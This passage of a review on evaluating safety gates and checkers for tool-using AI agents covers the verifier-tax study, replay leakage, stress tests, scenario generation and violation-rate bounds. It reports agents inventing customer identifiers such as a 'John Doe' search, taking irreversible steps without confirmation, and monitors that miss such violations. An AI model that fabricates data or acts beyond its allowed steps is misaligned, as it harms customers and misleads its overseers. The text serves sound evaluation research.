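The totals also don't show what happened to individual tasks. Of the 15 tasks with violations, ten may have become failures and one may have become safe. Alternatively, five may have become safe and six may have failed, while false blocks ruined four tasks that the agent used to complete safely. Both cases produce the same table, but repairing the gate would recover lost work only in the second. An evaluator should therefore compare results task by task, and also count violations in failed tasks, since an agent that cancels the wrong booking has usually both committed a violation and failed the task.

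### The "verifier tax" study

Sah and colleagues use the term "verifier tax" for the extra conversation and computing that checks add without guaranteeing that tasks end safely. They tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in τ-bench's simulated airline and shop. Each model attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks three times in each of three set-ups, for a total of 2,970 runs.

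- Agent alone: every proposed call ran immediately.
- General checker: the same model also planned each step and checked each proposal against general instructions, for instance that the agent must confirm a customer's identity before changing an order.
- Policy checker: the checker's prompt also contained the airline's or shop's rules.

After a rejection, the agent could revise its proposal. If three attempts in one turn failed, the last proposal ran anyway. A script then checked each run for three kinds of violation: changing something before verifying identity, taking an irreversible step without explicit confirmation, and using made-up data such as an invented customer number. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the percentage completed safely.

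| Model and domain | Agent alone | General checker | Policy checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

The paper also reports that the checker intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop domain. Dantas and colleagues write in their survey that 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but that fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly in most settings. Those numbers are right, although the 94% comes from one model in one domain. The survey labels the finding "Enforcement reduces SSR", which is wrong because safe success did not fall in any of the eight comparisons. It was already close to zero when the agent worked alone, and for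 GLM-4-9B in the airline domain it rose from one run in 150 to eight with the general checker.

The 94.1% is also hard to reconcile with the other results. If the checker had stopped nearly all violations in the shop, the share of tasks completed with a violation should have fallen sharply, but it only moved from 21.2% to 20.9%. The checker and the script were probably counting different things. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the shop involved made-up identifiers. In the paper's example, a customer hesitates to share personal details, so the agent searches for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepts this. The checker's instructions required it to approve every customer search, so it would have approved this one.

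Dantas and colleagues say safe success was low because agents invent identifiers to get around a block. But the John Doe search happened in a run without a checker, so there was no block to get around. Rejections also seem to have done less damage than the survey implies. Among runs with a checker, 21.3% succeeded when there were no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% when there were only rejections, and 7.7% when there were both, counting completions with a violation. The agent had three rejections in a row in only 28 runs. Sah and colleagues report recovery near zero after safety rejections in the shop, but for GPT-OSS-20B that figure comes from just three rejections.

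The extra computing is better established. Agents with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Some of the extra tokens went to the planning step, and the study didn't test planning without checking, so the checker's own share is unknown. The study is good evidence that a small model checking its own proposals can use a lot of extra computing and achieve little, but much weaker evidence that blocking unsafe actions makes agents fail.

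### Why hand-written gates did better

The four gates that Reddy and colleagues wrote for an airline raised a small model's success by about 12 percentage points. Part of the contrast with the verifier-tax study disappears when both are judged by the same measure. Reddy and colleagues counted a task as successful if the database ended in the right state, so an agent that never asked for confirmation could still succeed. By that measure, the checkers in the verifier-tax study had a disappointing but modest effect, changing success by between −3.4 and +2.6 percentage points.

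The rules differed greatly. The cancellation gate, which accounted for most of the airline gain, read the booking from the database and made no false blocks. The model checker judged the conversation and had the same weaknesses as the agent it was checking. Sah and colleagues propose using code instead of the model to check identifiers, rejecting any that didn't come from an earlier tool result. They didn't build or test this rule, which would also have to accept order numbers that the customer supplies.

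How much a block helps also depends on the task. If the agent should refuse a cancellation request, blocking the cancellation leaves the database correct, and the agent only has to avoid making another mistake. If the agent has no valid customer number, it still needs one after the block. Only the customer can provide it, and the agent may not ask.

Feedback could also explain some of the difference. Both designs gave the agent a reason for each rejection, but an agent can tell from a specific reason, such as "bought over 24 hours ago, not insured", that retrying won't help, whereas it may guess again after a vague objection. Neither study compared informative messages with generic ones. Dantas and colleagues describe another system, Agent-C, which replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one and completed more tasks as a result. That fits the idea that what the agent does after a block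 matters as much as the block itself.

These explanations are plausible but untested. A direct test would use one agent and one set of tasks, vary the rule and the message separately, and report both ordinary and safe success.

### Replaying old decisions without hindsight

Replaying past incidents, as in the earlier test of evidence thresholds, is usually the easiest way to start testing an agent or a gate. Kekatos and colleagues could test their monitors without running any agents because the AgentDojo benchmark comes with about 36,700 recorded runs.

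The main danger is replay leakage, as in the earlier example of a ticket's closing note. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou also warn about post-incident reports and labels written later. Some leaks are less obvious. Suppose an outage happened on 3 March and an engineer renamed its ticket the next day to "Payments down, expired certificate". A filter on the date of the incident would still let the agent read the answer in the title. The team needs the ticket, runbooks, configurations and permissions as they stood at the moment of the decision. A runbook that gained a section on expired certificates after the outage would also leak the answer.

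Each study should state which data it froze and which it looked up again. A simple test for leakage is to rerun the replay without the logs and metrics. If the agent still names the right cause, it got the answer from somewhere else, possibly from its training data if the incident was public. Hindsight can also affect the people who label past decisions, so they should see only what the agent sees.

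Replay also allows a fair comparison between gates. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) replays the same proposed actions under different policies, so differences in the results can't come from variation in the agent's behaviour. Its scenarios come in pairs, one with a change that makes the action wrong and one with a change that doesn't, and it reports how often a gate blocks harmless actions. For example, while a refund is waiting for approval, a colleague might issue the same refund or only correct a spelling mistake in the customer's address. A gate that blocks after any change to the order would stop the refund in both cases, but it would get a perfect score on a test that included only the duplicate refund.

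### Stress tests

Past incidents include few of the unusual situations in which agents do the most damage, so teams have to create some. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou recommend making tools fail and planting untrustworthy text in the sources the agent reads, in addition to the missing signals and contradictory readings described earlier. For a refund agent, a useful test would be a tool timeout that arrives after the payment has gone through.

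Each stress case needs a normal counterpart. Suppose two agents each face 50 incidents with an essential signal missing and 50 with all the evidence present. Agent A abstains in 45 of the incomplete cases and 5 of the complete ones. Agent B abstains in 25 of each. Both agents abstain in half of their cases, but only A abstains more often when evidence is missing.

A test must also tempt the agent to break the rule. Reddy and colleagues added a gate to a function-calling benchmark, BFCL, and it blocked nothing in 200 tasks, so the test provided no information about how well it blocks. They looked for another benchmark that could test their airline method and found none that met all their conditions. The closest, WorkBench, has tools that permit forbidden changes, but its cooperative tasks rarely lead agents to attempt any. Their result implies a rough formula for the gain from a gate:

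overall gain ≈ share of tasks where the gate blocks something × gain on those tasks.

At the airline this is 0.52 × 19.2 ≈ 10 percentage points, most of the measured 12.4-point gain. An organisation whose agent rarely attempts forbidden actions should expect a much smaller gain in completed work, though the gate may still be worth having for the damage it prevents.

### Simulated scenarios before release

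Writing scenarios by hand takes a long time in industries with hundreds of regulations. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose generating them from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles and rules. Their method has these steps:

1. Define what the agent may do, in which fields, under which rules and with how much independence.
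2. For each regulation, generate a case where the agent should apply it and a case where it should detect a violation. If the rule has a number in it, such as a duty to report transactions above 10,000 dollars, add cases just above and just below.
3. Generate cases that test how the agent calculates business figures, and attacks on each action it may take.
4. Run the agent on the scenarios and have a language model judge the responses.
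5. Approve the agent if it passes at least 95%, require a person's approval between 80% and 95%, and block its release below 80%.

The pilot compared ways of generating scenarios and did not certify any agent. A language model wrote 1,800 scenarios for financial, insurance and healthcare agents in the United States and Vietnam. In each industry, the model worked from the ontology, text extracts of it, a set of invented user types, or only the agent's role and industry.

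| Scenarios based on | Regulatory requirements covered | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| Invented user types | 33% | 53% |
| Text extracts | 45% | 57% |
| Full ontology | 48% | 40% |

The ontology covered significantly more of the 125 requirements than the invented user types did, but its lead over the two other methods could be due to chance. It detected the fewest planted faults, although only 25 faults were planted and the pattern varied between models. Coverage is a poor substitute for fault detection because a scenario can concern the right regulation and still not expose an agent that applies it wrongly. The proposed certificate requires 95% coverage, about twice what the best method achieved. Language models did all the judging, and Tuan and Sanyal leave comparison with human judges to later work.

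The pass mark treats all failures alike, so an agent could pass despite telling a customer in one scenario that the bank has reported him for money laundering. Weak agents can also pass when the test suite is small. With 30 scenarios per suite, as in the pilot, a 95% pass mark allows one failure, so an agent that fails 10% of such scenarios would still have an 18% chance of passing.

### Staged rollout

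Only live work shows how an agent behaves with real customers and colleagues. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou recommend separating three modes, in which the agent only suggests actions, acts under supervision, or acts alone within tight limits. The team should set the agent's privileges and the gate's rules for each mode in advance, and use audits after incidents to test whether someone can reconstruct a decision from the records.

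The recommendation stage can reveal errors that nobody thought to simulate. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, where it processed real cases but its decisions did not take effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters.

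Missed violations are hard to count in live work because nobody investigates a call that went through without trouble. The judge in the earlier example checked 100,000 calls and passed 97,560, of which 50 were wrong. An auditor who reviewed 1,000 of the passed calls at random would have a 60% chance of finding none of those 50. Planted test cases estimate the miss rate more efficiently, provided they resemble real errors.

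A stepped rollout can help separate the agent's effect from seasonal patterns and other changes. For example, six teams might start using the agent in random order, one each month, so that the teams still waiting provide a comparison. The cause can still be uncertain, because six teams is a small sample and they may share the same systems.

### The evaluation ladder and six questions

Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou sort evaluations into four levels, with higher levels requiring stronger evidence. They set minimum conditions, not passing scores, for claiming the higher levels.

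| Level | What the evaluation covers | Minimum condition |
|---|---|---|
| Response quality | Whether the agent's text is accurate and useful | Only an entry requirement for an agent that acts |
| Evidence fidelity | Whether its claims follow from the evidence | Each important claim has an identified source and time |
| Action validity | Whether its actions respected the checks and limits | A trace records the required checks, the policy constraints and the results |
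| Outcomes over time | What happened after its decisions | Traces link to later records, and the study explains how it treats other changes made at the same time |

A study should stop at the highest level its data can support. A company with few past incidents may be able to show that its agent's actions were valid but not that they improved anything, and it is better to claim only validity. The benchmark studies of gates described so far stop at action validity or below, since a simulated airline has no later business results to measure.

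The review also lists what every evaluation should report. These items work well as questions to ask anyone who claims that an agent's autonomy is assured.

1. Which systems and records can the agent's decisions change?
2. What do its credentials allow it to do there?
3. Which actions does the gate block, and which need a person's approval?
4. Which checks run before an action, and where are their results?
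5. What does the trace record, and for how long does the organisation keep it?
6. If results improved, what is the evidence that the agent caused this?

It also makes sense to ask for the safe success rate with and without the checks, and for the number of tasks behind it.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose an agent makes n independent decisions in a test without a single violation. The true violation rate p could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, set the chance of seeing no violations to 5%:

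(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This value is the 95% upper bound. The approximation works well once n is above about 30.

| Decisions without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A test of 3,000 decisions with no violations puts the upper bound on the violation rate near 0.1%. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day could still break a rule once a day on average. If the test had found one violation, the bound would be about 0.16%. The team would need about three million decisions without a violation to support a claim of no more than one violation in a million, the kind of rate that engineers of safety-critical systems aim for.

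FORGE, the graph-based monitor described earlier, stopped confidential data from leaving in all five trials of its test, so the top row applies. Five successful trials alone can't rule out a failure rate of 45%. FORGE applies fixed rules to a recorded graph, which is a separate reason to trust it, but that reason doesn't apply to a language model that gave five good answers.

The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. If a team runs 50 tasks 60 times each, it has 3,000 results, but an agent that handles a task correctly once may handle it correctly every time. In the extreme case, the test contains only 50 independent results, and the bound is 5.8% instead of 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the agent's real work and that the audit detects every violation. If the audit detects only 80% of them, the 0.1% bound rises to about 0.125%. A new model,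 tool or policy may change the violation rate, so the team can't simply add earlier results to the count.

### How strong the published evidence is

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a scheme from medical research, to grade the evidence for nine main claims about specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. Each claim started at High and lost one level for each of these problems in its evidence: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions too far from real use, and too little data for a precise figure. The lowest level is Very Low.

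| Claim | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | One benchmark with 16 agents and 2,000 cases | Moderate |
| Over 90% of model-written temporal-logic formulas have valid syntax | At least four studies | Moderate |
| 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language have the right meaning | One benchmark | Very Low |
| Runtime rules achieve full compliance in closed domains | Two studies | Very Low |
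| A program can find structural faults in a workflow in under a second | One study of 18 workflows | Very Low |
| Probabilistic monitoring warns up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | One study | Very Low |
| Enforcement lowers the safe success rate | One study | Very Low |
| Self-criticism improves a model's plans by about 20% | One study | Very Low |
| Models produce correct proofs for 86% of programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker | One study | Very Low |

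A grade of Very Low means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one, not that the claim is false. The grades are generous in one respect, because Dantas and colleagues started at High, whereas GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low. They argue that a benchmark with fixed tasks and automatic scoring is closer to a controlled study, and they tell readers who disagree to lower every grade by one level. They did not assess publication bias, the tendency of successful results to be published more often.

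The survey followed PRISMA, a standard for reporting systematic reviews. One author searched six databases between 20 and 29 May 2026, found 71 unique records and included 38 studies. The team didn't register its plan in advance or keep records of individual screening decisions, so nobody can check why a particular paper was left out.

In September, three of the survey's authors tested its selection of studies by repeating the search and screening the 37 papers it returned. All three agreed on 32, which suggests that the criteria were fairly clear. But the repeated search found only 13 of the survey's 38 studies. It also found 11 papers that the survey had missed and all three judged relevant. Ten of these were available before the original search, including GuardAgent, a well-known system for checking agents' actions.

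All three reviewers also rejected three papers that the survey includes. They did so because the papers are about translating ordinary language into logic and don't involve an agent. These papers supply most of the evidence for the claim about valid syntax, which is one of only two claims rated Moderate.
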